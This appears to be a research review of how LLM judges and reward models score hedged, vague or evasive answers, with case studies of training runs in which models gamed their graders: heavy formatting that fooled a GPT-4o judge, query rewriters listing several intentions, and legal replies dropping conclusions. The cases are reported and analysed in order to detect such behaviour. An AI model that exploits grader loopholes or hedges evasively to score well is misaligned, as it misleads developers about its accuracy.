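GPT-4o was also stricter with wrong answers when they sounded uncertain, marking 11.4% of them correct, compared with 17.9% when they were neutral. Under equal scoring, hedging lowers a model's expected score at any level of confidence when GPT-4o is the judge. At 50% confidence, hedging would reduce the chance of being marked correct by about 13 percentage points.

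GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, passed hedged answers slightly more often than neutral ones: 88.5% against 86.5% when the answer was right, and 11.5% against 8.3% when it was wrong. Hedging would raise the expected pass rate of a model that was 50% confident in its answer by about 2.6 points. This is weak evidence of a real preference, since the difference for wrong answers is only five replies out of 156, and the judge marked hedged right answers down slightly when they came from a different model. Still, these two judges, released by the same company within months of each other, could have pushed a model in opposite directions.

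The bias also appeared when judges chose between two answers. Llama-3-8B picked the right answer over a wrong one 77.0% of the time when both were neutral, but 46.8% when only the right answer sounded uncertain. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's ordinary replies to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% after the researchers added uncertainty to GPT-4o's replies.

Human graders' accuracy changed much less. Nine annotators, working in groups of three with the reference answer in front of them, marked 87.3% of the neutral answers correctly and 87.0% of the uncertain ones. These overall figures could hide opposite changes on right and wrong answers. But if the sample resembled the full set, in which most answers are right, a strong bias against hedging would have lowered accuracy on the uncertain answers. The annotators agreed with one another less often about uncertain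 answers (an average kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for neutral ones, where 1 is perfect agreement), so hedging may have made some cases harder to decide.

EMBER's judges date from 2023 and 2024, so its figures may not apply to current ones. EMBER found that better prompts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It doesn't report a test with SimpleQA's full instructions, which explicitly permit hedging and might reduce the bias further.

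### Reward models and human preferences

In 2026, Fein and colleagues found evidence of the same bias in five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading reward-model benchmark. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

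Fein and colleagues argue that a capable reward model should rank direct right answers highest, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and finally direct wrong ones. The order of the last two matters most here, because a wrong answer does less damage when it is hedged. The reward models instead scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones.

But a reward model usually has no answer key. If it misclassifies a wrong answer as correct, it will naturally score the direct version higher. To test for this, the researchers found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers and removed it. The corrected reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. Some of the original bias was therefore a general penalty on hedging words, whether or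 not the doubt was justified.

An LLM judge without an answer key can behave similarly. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated job interviews with identical technical content, written in either a confident or a hedged style. It judged that 7 of 11 confident interviews showed at least a basic understanding, compared with 2 of 11 hedged ones. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the same direction as in the larger studies.

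It is less clear how much of this comes from the people whose choices train these systems. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public votes between two models' answers, lists as a limitation that voters may favour long, confident answers over cautious ones, but does not measure this. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human preference data and found that outright refusals did little to distinguish the answers people chose from those they rejected. Chosen answers were only slightly longer, averaging 956 characters compared with 940 for rejected ones. Neither paper isolates the effect of hedging.

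Hedges can affect whether people believe a statement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a collaboration task in which participants accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong statements. When the researchers added hedges to exactly those statements, acceptance fell to 34%. Hedges based on the system's own uncertainty, which also appeared on some correct statements, had no statistically significant effect. People seem to use a hedge as a clue to whether a statement is correct, which is sensible if hedges are accurate but can count against an honest answer that happens to be right.

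### Why the bias can run either way

A judge without an answer key has a reason to treat doubt as a sign of error, because the models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged wrong answers about twice as often as right ones. Marking down hedged answers would therefore catch some errors, but it would also penalise right answers that sound unsure. A judge with the key can check the answer directly, but it may still have learned to associate hedging with error. In both cases, marking down hedged answers discourages hedging and rewards confident guesses.

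Leniency towards vague answers has a different cause. A judge checks whether an answer matches or contradicts the reference answer, and a vague statement may do neither. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested answers altered to add traits such as vagueness, and found that reward models and LLM judges both favoured the vague answers more often than people did. This is compatible with the bias against "I'm not sure", because a sentence such as "the date depends on several factors" is vague without admitting any doubt.

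A single judge could therefore mark down honest expressions of doubt and still reward evasive ones. If a developer trained a model against such a judge, the model could score higher by replacing "I think it was 1889, but I'm not sure" with a smooth paragraph that never gives a specific year. This is a prediction from the grading evidence, and it is why the audit tests hedged answers and meta-commentary separately.

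Length can also hide an error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do, even when the shorter ones are more accurate. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o with the SimpleQA instructions as a judge for training. They gave a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for either of the other grades, so abstentions and errors scored the same. They warn that weaker judges may accept "excessively long but incorrect responses" and so lead to reward hacking, but they give no figures for how often this happens.

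*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises captions with more uncertain phrases than their length justifies, because hedging itself was expected to fool the judge.

Newer graders don't always favour length. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model scored right answers higher when they were wordy, while several recent ones scored them lower, sometimes by so much that a short wrong answer beat a long right one. The developers of the recent models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto another, because features such as length and agreeableness tend to occur together in the data. So after any change to a grader, the developer needs to rerun the whole audit, including the forms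 that showed no problem before.

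## Finding out whether training makes a model hedge

A lenient grader can make hedging worth more marks, but a model will learn to hedge only if it produces hedged answers during training and those answers score better than its other replies to the same questions. No experiment seems to have varied the penalties for errors and abstentions while counting hedged answers separately, so the evidence has to come from training runs done for other purposes.

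### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that training makes a model hedge would be hedging and the score rising together during training while accuracy stays the same. A developer can check for this by saving copies of the model at intervals, asking each copy the same questions, and recording the average score, the share of right answers and the share of hedged ones. The accuracy figure has to come from an answer key or from people, because the training grader's mistakes would distort it.

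Training a model to hedge may change its score only slightly. If a model is 30% confident of every answer, its plain answers average −0.40 in the earlier worked example and its hedged ones −0.25. If training raises the share of hedged answers from 10% to 70%, the average score rises by 0.09, but the model is still right 30% of the time. A developer who watched only the score would think the model had improved modestly.

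Hedging can rise for other reasons. Training often makes replies longer, and longer replies contain more words like "possibly", so the count of hedges has to be adjusted for length. A model may also get better at hedging the answers it is likely to get wrong, which helps readers.

A control run would help to identify the cause. It would use the same starting model and questions, but its grader would always penalise a wrong hedged answer. If hedging rose only under the lenient grader, the leniency would be the likely cause. Both runs need repeating several times, because a model can learn to exploit a loophole in some runs but not others.

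### Image captions

The closest thing to such a comparison is in *ClaimDiff-RL*, which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long image captions. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, received the image, the model's caption and a reference caption that Gemini had written. It listed the differences between the two captions, checked each one against the image and recorded any errors in either caption. False claims carried a weight of 1.6, missing or incomplete details 1.25 and style faults 1.

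In the main version of the reward, a caption scored 0.5 if its weighted errors equalled those of the reference caption, more if it had fewer and less if it had more. Suppose the judge finds five differences, and the only error is the model's claim that an orange car is red. The caption then scores 0.4. If it had said "red or orange", or "possibly red", the judge might have found nothing false in it, and it would have scored 0.5 even though the reader still wouldn't know the car's colour.

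The researchers discouraged this in two ways. They told the judge to treat "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly showed the answer, and to accept such wording when the image was ambiguous. They also counted hedging phrases automatically. Each caption could have one for every 90 words without penalty, and each extra phrase cut the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra phrases cut it by 39% in total.

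The count includes hedges even when the image justifies them. Its list contains "about", "around" and "looks like", so "around 40 people" uses up the allowance even when nobody could count the crowd exactly. The judge's instruction is better targeted, but it works only if the judge follows it.

The researchers observed hedging but didn't establish that training had increased it. They trained one model with the phrase penalty and one without, keeping the other reward settings the same. The captions contained 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it. The lower rate is slightly below the threshold of about 1.1 per 100 words at which the penalty begins, as one would expect if training removed hedges only until they were no longer penalised.

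However, the researchers don't report how often the model hedged before reinforcement learning. It had already trained on two million captions written by Gemini, which may have contained many hedges. The penalty could therefore have reduced hedging the model had learned from those captions, rather than stopped reinforcement learning from causing it.

The table shows how the phrase penalty and the error weights affected accuracy. The counts are averages per caption across 160 images that have human-written captions.

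| Weights for style faults, omissions and false claims | Phrase penalty | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | No | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | No | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | Yes | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | No | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The two middle rows are nearly the same, so the extra hedging didn't make the captions noticeably more accurate, though it may have improved their score slightly. On a separate set of 3,000 images, the researchers compared the model's captions with Gemini's, much as the training reward did. Without the phrase penalty, the model made 0.52 more errors per caption than Gemini, and with the penalty it made 0.68 more. So the model that hedged more did better on a measure close to its reward and about equally well on the human-written captions, which is the pattern to look for. But the differences are small, and the comparison seems to rest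 on one run of each kind.

The first row comes closest here to equal penalties, because a false claim was penalised no more than an omission. That model omitted the least and made the most false claims. As the relative penalty for false claims rose, the captions contained fewer of them and omitted more. This fits the prediction by Kalai and colleagues that equal scoring encourages guessing. It doesn't show whether equal scoring encourages hedging, because the researchers don't report a hedging rate for each set of weights.

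They also trained models with a simpler reward, in which the judge marked the whole caption out of ten. They instructed the judge to penalise false claims more than omissions, and to penalise "strategic hedging when the image evidence is clear". False claims fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more. The average score on a public captioning test was 69.5 before this training. It fell to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption and 65.8 when it didn't, but rose to 71.5 with the claim-by-claim reward.

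These models reduced their risk of error by saying less. A developer who measured only hedging phrases could have missed the change, because a model can leave a car out of a caption without using a word like "possibly".

### Legal answers without a conclusion

A model can also stop giving answers when the reward doesn't depend on whether it gives one. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions. They prompted it to end with a line such as "Answer: Yes", but the reward depended only on the reply's length and how many citations and legal terms it contained.

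On 320 test questions, the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy fell from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.072, because a reply without an answer counted as wrong. The average reply grew from 107 words to 193. Citations rose from about one in every 18 replies to about three in every five, and the use of legal terms increased by a similar factor.

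Sahoo and Shenk describe this as the model learning not to commit itself, but they also give a simpler possible explanation. The system stopped each reply at 256 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens, and replies averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. The answer line was supposed to come last, so the limit may have cut it off. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that to future work.

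The few answers the model still gave after training don't settle the matter. It was right in 65.7% of the roughly 35 replies that contained an answer, compared with 55.6% before training. On a smaller test set, it answered only five questions and got one right.

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best response to this kind of reward. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long and legal-sounding text with or without an answer line, but then a long essay that ends in "Answer: Yes" scores the same as one that doesn't. Never answering has an advantage in the proof only because the proof compares long essays with short answers. The reward therefore favoured length, and favoured leaving out the answer only if the answer took up space.

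The experiment is weak evidence about equal penalties, because its reward penalised neither errors nor abstentions. The researchers call a missing answer "abstention", but the model didn't say it was unsure. A legal discussion that reaches no conclusion is closer to meta-commentary than to abstention. The result does show that a reward can make such replies common even if nobody meant to encourage evasion.

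### Search queries with several meanings

*CoRe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which hedging itself seems to have raised the reward. Its model rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform, using the last video a person watched as a clue to what they want. For example, if someone watches a pasta recipe and then searches for "sauce", the model might write "tomato sauce for pasta".

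The training reward came from the platform's relevance model, which estimates how well a query matches a video. A rewritten query scored well if it was a better match for videos that people had clicked on than for videos they had ignored. During a pilot, the rewriter began adding clauses that named several possible intentions. In the pasta example, it might add "or pizza sauce, or sauce brands".

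Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to the relevance model's slight bias towards videos that shared more keywords with the query. The clicked videos covered a wider range of intentions than the ignored ones, so adding clauses to the query raised their scores more. A second loophole was that the relevance model processed only the first 30 tokens of a query, and the reward did not penalise the rewriter for exceeding that limit.

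An automatic monitor detected the problem when queries grew longer and more of them hit the limit, even though the reward-based measures were still improving. The team then added small penalties for length and for hitting the limit, and tested them by training two models on the same week of data. With the penalties, the average query fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the share that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%.

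One result from that test doesn't fit the explanation very well. If extra intentions raised the scores of clicked videos, discouraging them should have lowered those scores, but the average match with clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394. The extra clauses may have helped on the training data but not on the following week's searches, which the team used for testing. The team also reports only the length of the queries and how often they hit the limit, not how many intentions they included, so its account of the hedging rests on reading the queries.

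Even so, this is the clearest report of a model learning to list several candidates because the grader rewarded any overlap. Graders that accept any list containing the right answer create the same incentive, but rewriting searches differs from answering questions. A search query has no single right answer, a broad query may sometimes be useful, and the rewriter couldn't abstain.

### Formatting that misled a judge

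The next case did use equal scoring on factual questions. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes a run in which GPT-4o graded answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o used the SimpleQA grading instructions. A correct answer scored 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both scored 0.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made little progress for about 400 training steps. The share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct then jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to 95% on 150 SimpleQA questions not seen in training. Such a sudden, large gain on unfamiliar facts was suspicious, so Su checked whether the replies contained the reference answers.

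Most of them didn't. In a sample from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the SimpleQA replies correct, but only 6.7% of all the replies contained the reference answer or its main words. Among the replies marked correct, 85% lacked it. Before training, GPT-4o had marked 5.3% correct and 8.0% had contained the reference answer. The score had risen about sixfold while accuracy had, if anything, fallen. (The post doesn't explain why this sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%.)

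The model's replies had become longer and full of headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. When GPT-4o marked the same replies five times, the results hardly changed, so the high marks weren't due to random variation in the judge.

Su then asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers in a similar way without changing their content. The share of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This suggests that the judge favoured the format, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 have more factual knowledge than a small Qwen model and may have corrected some answers. Checking the reformatted replies for the reference answers would have shown whether they did.

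The run shows that a model can learn to exploit an LLM judge under equal scoring, even when the judge has detailed instructions. Mao and colleagues had warned of something similar when they used the same instructions for training. The run doesn't show that the model learned to hedge. Sections headed "Key context" or "Clarification" might contain meta-commentary, but Su measured formatting and length, not doubt or evasion.

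Only one of the 16 runs in the series behaved this way. Three other runs trained on HotpotQA alone with the same judge, each starting from a different model, and none learned to exploit the loophole. Su later replaced the grading prompt with a five-line version, in which the judge decides whether the reply and the reference answer mean the same thing, and saw no further cases. The shorter prompt may have helped, but it contains no rule for hedged answers, so a developer who used it would still need to check how the grader scores them.

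### Which loopholes a model finds

Some flaws in a judge go unused during reinforcement learning partly because the model has to produce a pattern before the judge can reward it, and the judge has to accept that pattern often enough to reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether how often the model produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it could predict which loophole a model would exploit first.

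They multiplied the share of replies that contained a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Each training step used 256 replies, so a pattern that appeared in 4% of them and that the judge wrongly accepted 60% of the time would receive about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepted 90% of the time but that appeared in only 0.3% of replies would receive fewer than one.

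The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with seven different judges. The patterns were crude tricks, such as replying with only "{" or only the words "Thought process:". On its own, the model used them in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them.

The model came to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest predicted number of rewards, a measure that combines how often the model produced a pattern with how often the judge accepted it. Acceptance rate alone would have picked the right pattern in six of those runs, and production rate alone in two. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two added patterns, chosen so that one was more common and the other more effective. The combined measure was right in all six.

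None of the patterns was a hedged answer, and the researchers tested only one small model on mathematics. But if the result extends to hedging, hedging starts with an advantage over these tricks because models already do it. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about a quarter of their wrong answers without being trained to. If a tenth of a model's replies were wrong and hedged, and the judge rewarded 30% of those, the model would earn about eight undeserved rewards per step. In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern that initially earned fewer than about two per step.

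That comparison is only rough, because a pattern also has to earn more reward than the model's other replies. GRPO, the training method used here, compares replies to the same question with each other, so a pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time gains little if the judge accepts ordinary replies almost as often. In one run, Lyu and colleagues predicted that the model would exploit a pattern with a 30% acceptance rate, but it didn't, probably because the judge was already accepting 26% of the model's other replies.

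The same reasoning explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A rewarded reply has little effect on training when most replies in its group are also rewarded, but a large effect when the other seven in a group of eight fail, whether or not it deserved the reward. Hedging that exploits a lenient judge should therefore appear first on questions the model usually gets wrong. Honest hedging would also be more common on those questions, so finding hedging there wouldn't show which kind it was.

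Blocking one loophole can also lead a model to another. In two runs, the researchers made the judge reject the pattern that the model had exploited before. The model then exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Even when the judge was unchanged, a pattern that was rare at first sometimes overtook the one that was most common early on. A developer who penalises "possibly" should therefore check until training ends whether the replies have become vaguer or shorter.

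### What carries over to new questions

A habit that a model learns from a grader matters more if it spreads beyond the training questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with models of seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so the scheme rewarded abstention instead of penalising it as much as a rejected answer.

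Rewarding a particular wrong answer had little effect on answers to other questions. In one test, the grader rewarded wrong answers by an arbitrary rule that accepted about 35% of them. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. The models had memorised individual answers that earned the reward.

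The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance explain that a model can reuse a form on any question. They didn't test hedging phrases, but the same reasoning should apply, since "it may have been" fits almost any answer, while a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower can't be reused for a question about a river.

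A learned habit may also depend on the prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught models to associate harmful behaviour with a special mode. This reduced the behaviour when the prompt didn't mention the mode, but prompts similar to those that did could bring it back. Tests for hedging should therefore include both ordinary users' questions and prompts in the style of the training data.

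Carry-over can be strong across a whole category of questions. One judge in the study by Yue and Vance was too doubtful about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included 12 such capitals that the model, Llama 3.1 8B, had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the other former capitals it had known beforehand, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states.

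The model could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

The judge also assigned a high probability, 0.96, to Rome being the capital of the Roman Republic. But to teach the model to abstain, the researchers had set the judge to accept only answers it rated above 0.98. With that threshold, a small difference in the judge's confidence between former and present-day states led the model to refuse almost every question about former states.

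To confirm the cause, the researchers copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 training answers. They used a more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused to answer questions about 5% of the former capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted, compared with 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall abstention rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the change.

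Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to reject the same right answers. With a majority vote of five judges at the strict threshold, the two models tested refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had previously got right.

These models learned to abstain rather than hedge, but the same mechanism might teach a model to hedge on one subject if a judge accepted vague answers mainly on that subject. The model's average hedging rate might hardly change. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could check for it by counting hedged answers separately for each kind of question, before and after training.

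## Measuring how often a model hedges and how much its answers say

Counting hedged answers before and after training can show that a model hedges more, but not whether it has become more honest or only harder to mark wrong. To tell these apart, the developer also needs to know whether each reply commits to an answer, whether its wording reflects the model's doubt, and which answer the model gives when it has to choose.

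### Labelling replies by kind

Researchers who study politicians and company executives have developed ways to label evasive answers. SemEval-2026 Task 6, a competition to detect evasion in interviews with US presidents, used nine labels in three classes. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes them. The table applies the labels to invented replies to the question "In which year did the Eiffel Tower open?"

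| Class | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "1889." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "It opened for the fair that marked the centenary of the French Revolution." |
| Ambivalent | General | "In the late nineteenth century." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "It opened in May." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Paris is lovely in the spring." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "What matters is how Parisians came to love it." |
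| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I'd rather not say." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the one in Paris or the replica in Las Vegas?" |

This scheme separates an open "I don't know" from a reply that only seems to respond. By contrast, *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) sorts executives' answers to analysts on earnings calls into direct, intermediate and fully evasive, and counts both an open refusal ("we don't provide that granularity") and a change of subject as fully evasive. That may suit an investor who only wants the figure, but it would group a language model's abstentions with its meta-commentary.

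Neither scheme has an obvious place for "possibly 1889". The reply gives the year, which makes it explicit, but Ma and colleagues list phrases such as "I think" and "it's possible" as signs of an intermediate answer. For language models, it is better to give each reply two labels:

- *What it offers:* one candidate, several candidates, a vague answer, general remarks about the question, a request for clarification, or an abstention.
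- *How sure it sounds:* plain or qualified.

Annotators can tick more than one kind of content, so they can record both halves of ChatGPT's reply about PGGB. They should mark correctness separately, because knowing that an answer is wrong may affect how evasive it seems.

Written rules should settle common borderline cases in advance. A qualifier should count only if it applies to the answer, so "It opened in 1889, and you may enjoy the view" counts as a plain statement. A candidate answer should count wherever it appears, even after three sentences of caution. "Likely" and "generally" should count as qualifiers, although Sadi and colleagues grouped them with plain statements. A closing suggestion to check an official website could be counted as a qualifier or not, as long as the rules specify which.

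Two people then label the same 200 or so replies without consulting each other. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 replies as qualified, but have only five of those in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 replies, but two people who each picked 10 at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. When hedging is rare, raw agreement can look high even if the annotators have different ideas of what a hedge is.

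Most disagreements between annotators concern answers that are neither clearly direct nor clearly evasive. Ma and colleagues first tried five levels of evasiveness, and kappa stayed below 0.5. With three levels it reached 0.83, but 10 of the 11 remaining disagreements in a sample of 100 answers involved the intermediate level. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) found a similar pattern when three annotators applied the nine political labels to answers by Romanian presidents. Kappa was 0.881 for claims of ignorance and 0.858 for explicit answers, but 0.464 for general answers and 0.364 for deflections.

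Ștefan and Nisioi give the example of a reporter who asked a president whether forests were a matter of national security. The president replied that they were "a matter of national spirit" and that he was confident things would change for the better. They label this reply a deflection, but a reader could also take it as an implied no.

The annotators disagreed even though they had studied worked examples, taken a 15-question screening quiz and met an expert three times over five weeks to discuss difficult cases. Merging the nine labels into three classes raised overall kappa from 0.678 to 0.843, so it makes sense to label replies in detail and merge the labels for the main figures. The annotators averaged 69 seconds per answer, so 200 replies would take each person just under four hours.

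Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi and colleagues had two raters whose kappa for correctness was 0.853. But both had marked replies that only asked for clarification as wrong instead of as abstentions, and the researchers changed 247 of 1,420 labels after a later check. For hedging, kappa was only 0.498 at first, and rose to 1.0 after the raters reread the definitions and scored those replies again. Perfect agreement on a second attempt is weak evidence of how well new annotators would apply the same definitions.

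### Counting hedge words or using an LLM judge

Labelling every reply by hand is too slow for a developer who wants to check each checkpoint, and the cheapest alternative is to count hedge words. *Who Flips?* (2026), which examines whether models change their answers when they meet counterarguments, uses a list that includes "but", "yet" and "may" and ignores capital letters. It would find three hedges in this sentence:

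"The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in May 1889, but its lifts weren't yet running."

It would find none in this one:

"The date depends on what counts as opening, and sources treat this differently."

A plain, correct answer therefore scores three and meta-commentary scores zero. The method also matches parts of words, so it would find "but" in "contribute". *Who Flips?* offers its lists only as "lightweight proxies" for a model's style.

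*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful list of hedges. It counts whole words only, leaves out "but" and "yet", and ignores a hedge if "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it. The list still has no entry for "I'm not sure", and this method can't distinguish "it could be 1889" from "visitors could use the stairs".

A longer list can make the problem worse. For a study of medical notes, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combined two earlier sources into a list of 536 terms. Three reviewers then judged whether each term made a statement more or less certain. They classed 104 as neutral, such as "conclusion", and 46 as expressing greater certainty, such as "definitely", so more than a quarter of the supposed hedges didn't signal doubt.

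Word counts are more useful for comparing similar texts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared people and language models on the same task, advising quiz-takers, and found that people used hedging words about 40% more often. The researchers adjusted for length by counting hedges per 100 words, as *ClaimDiff-RL* did for captions. They trusted their list of emphatic words less, because words such as "so" and "well" have many other uses.

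An LLM judge can take context into account. On the Romanian answers, a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.453 for the three broad classes, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.763. These are macro-F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms for each class and then average the classes, with 1 being perfect. With all nine labels, the best model scored 0.682. Scores also fell with more labels in the English competition, where the system in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) scored 0.80 for three classes and 0.59 for nine. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system had most trouble telling ambivalent replies from clear ones, which human annotators also found difficult.

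A judge may mistake a cautious tone for evasion. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model to label answers from earnings calls. In one call, an analyst asked, "Is that still expected to occur?" and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was "direct", but the model labelled it "intermediate". Just over half of the model's 152 errors were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, typically because they contained hedging language.

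Judges also differ in which labels they tend to assign. Ma and colleagues had two models label each answer, and used three models to settle the 3,645 cases where the first two disagreed. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 53.3% of these cases "direct", whereas GPT-5.2 labelled 56.7% "intermediate". A developer who used different judges for two checkpoints could therefore mistake a difference between the judges for a change in the model.

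Even a good judge can give a misleading rate when hedging is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are hedged, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other 900. It will report 90 + 45 = 135 hedged replies, a third of which are not hedged. If the developer has measured both error rates against human labels, the total is easy to correct:

true rate = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

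This corrects the rate but doesn't identify the 45 mislabelled replies, so a developer who wants to study the hedged replies still has to read them.

Asking the judge to reconsider is unlikely to help. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models as judges, including on whether replies about politics were hedged. The judges reversed 11.9% of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging when challenged with mild doubt, and 54.0% when falsely told that other reviewers disagreed. That task had no answer key, but in tasks that did, pressure changed right verdicts to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Disagreement among several judges before any challenge was the best inexpensive sign that a verdict might change, so a developer can run several judges and have people review the replies on which they disagree.

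### Testing whether a reply commits to an answer

A model can avoid committing to a claim without using many words from a hedge list. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, describe "strategic vagueness", in which a model uses phrases such as "some experts believe" or "many factors could be involved" and makes no falsifiable claim. They wrote five prompts likely to produce such replies and got at least one from each of three models, but they didn't try to estimate how common such replies are. They treat strategic vagueness as a hidden intention, but a developer can test for it without deciding whether the model intends anything.

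In this test, a reader sees only the reply and picks out the most specific claim in it that could turn out to be false. Very short replies must first be expanded into sentences, so "1889" becomes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". The reader doesn't see the question because someone who knows it may read an answer into a vague reply. A second person, who has the question but not the answer key, then decides whether the claim answers the question and how many possible answers it leaves open.

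| Reply | Years it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "The tower opened in 1889." | 1 |
| "The tower probably opened in 1889." | 1 |
| "The tower opened in 1889 or 1890." | 2 |
| "The tower opened in the 1880s." | 10 |
| "The date depends on what counts as opening." | Any |

"Probably 1889" wouldn't strictly be false if the tower had opened in 1887, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The reader should therefore ignore the qualifier and record only the candidate, 1889. Judging whether "probably" was the right word takes many replies.

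For some questions, a developer can calculate how much a reply narrows things down. If there are N equally likely answers and the reply leaves k of them, it provides log₂(N/k) bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Assuming every date is equally likely, an exact birthday provides about 8.5 bits, a month 3.6 and a season 2. A wrong date provides as many bits as the right one, so the developer should average right and wrong answers separately.

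Names and explanations have no natural N, but a four-point scale is enough for them: no claim, a claim about the topic that doesn't answer the question, a partial answer, and a full answer. The written rules need to state the required level of detail, because Ștefan and Nisioi's annotators often disagreed about when an answer was too general.

The usual mistake in this test is to treat a detailed answer as a committed one. When analysts asked for an amount or a percentage, executives sometimes listed specific actions without giving a number. Ma and colleagues' model labelled these answers direct because they were specific, but the human annotators labelled them intermediate. Similarly, a reply about the Eiffel Tower could give its height, its engineer and the number of rivets without mentioning the year. Length is a warning sign, because Ștefan and Nisioi found that general, partial and deflecting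 answers tended to be much longer than direct ones.

The test can also be unfair to a model that is vague for good reason. Nobody knows what year Homer composed the *Iliad*, so an answer that names a century may be as specific as the evidence allows. The test set should include a few questions like this, each with a note of how precise a good answer can be.

### Comparing hedges with errors and with doubt

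If a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, readers can use its hedges to decide what to check. The five models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

These rates explain why the AUROC was only 0.56, little better than the 0.5 expected by chance. If a random wrong answer is paired with a random right one, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one does in about 8%. In the other 70%, either both have a hedge or neither does, so hedging can't separate them. Counting each of those ties as half gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The published figure is slightly lower because it also uses a third level for emphatic wording such as "definitely".

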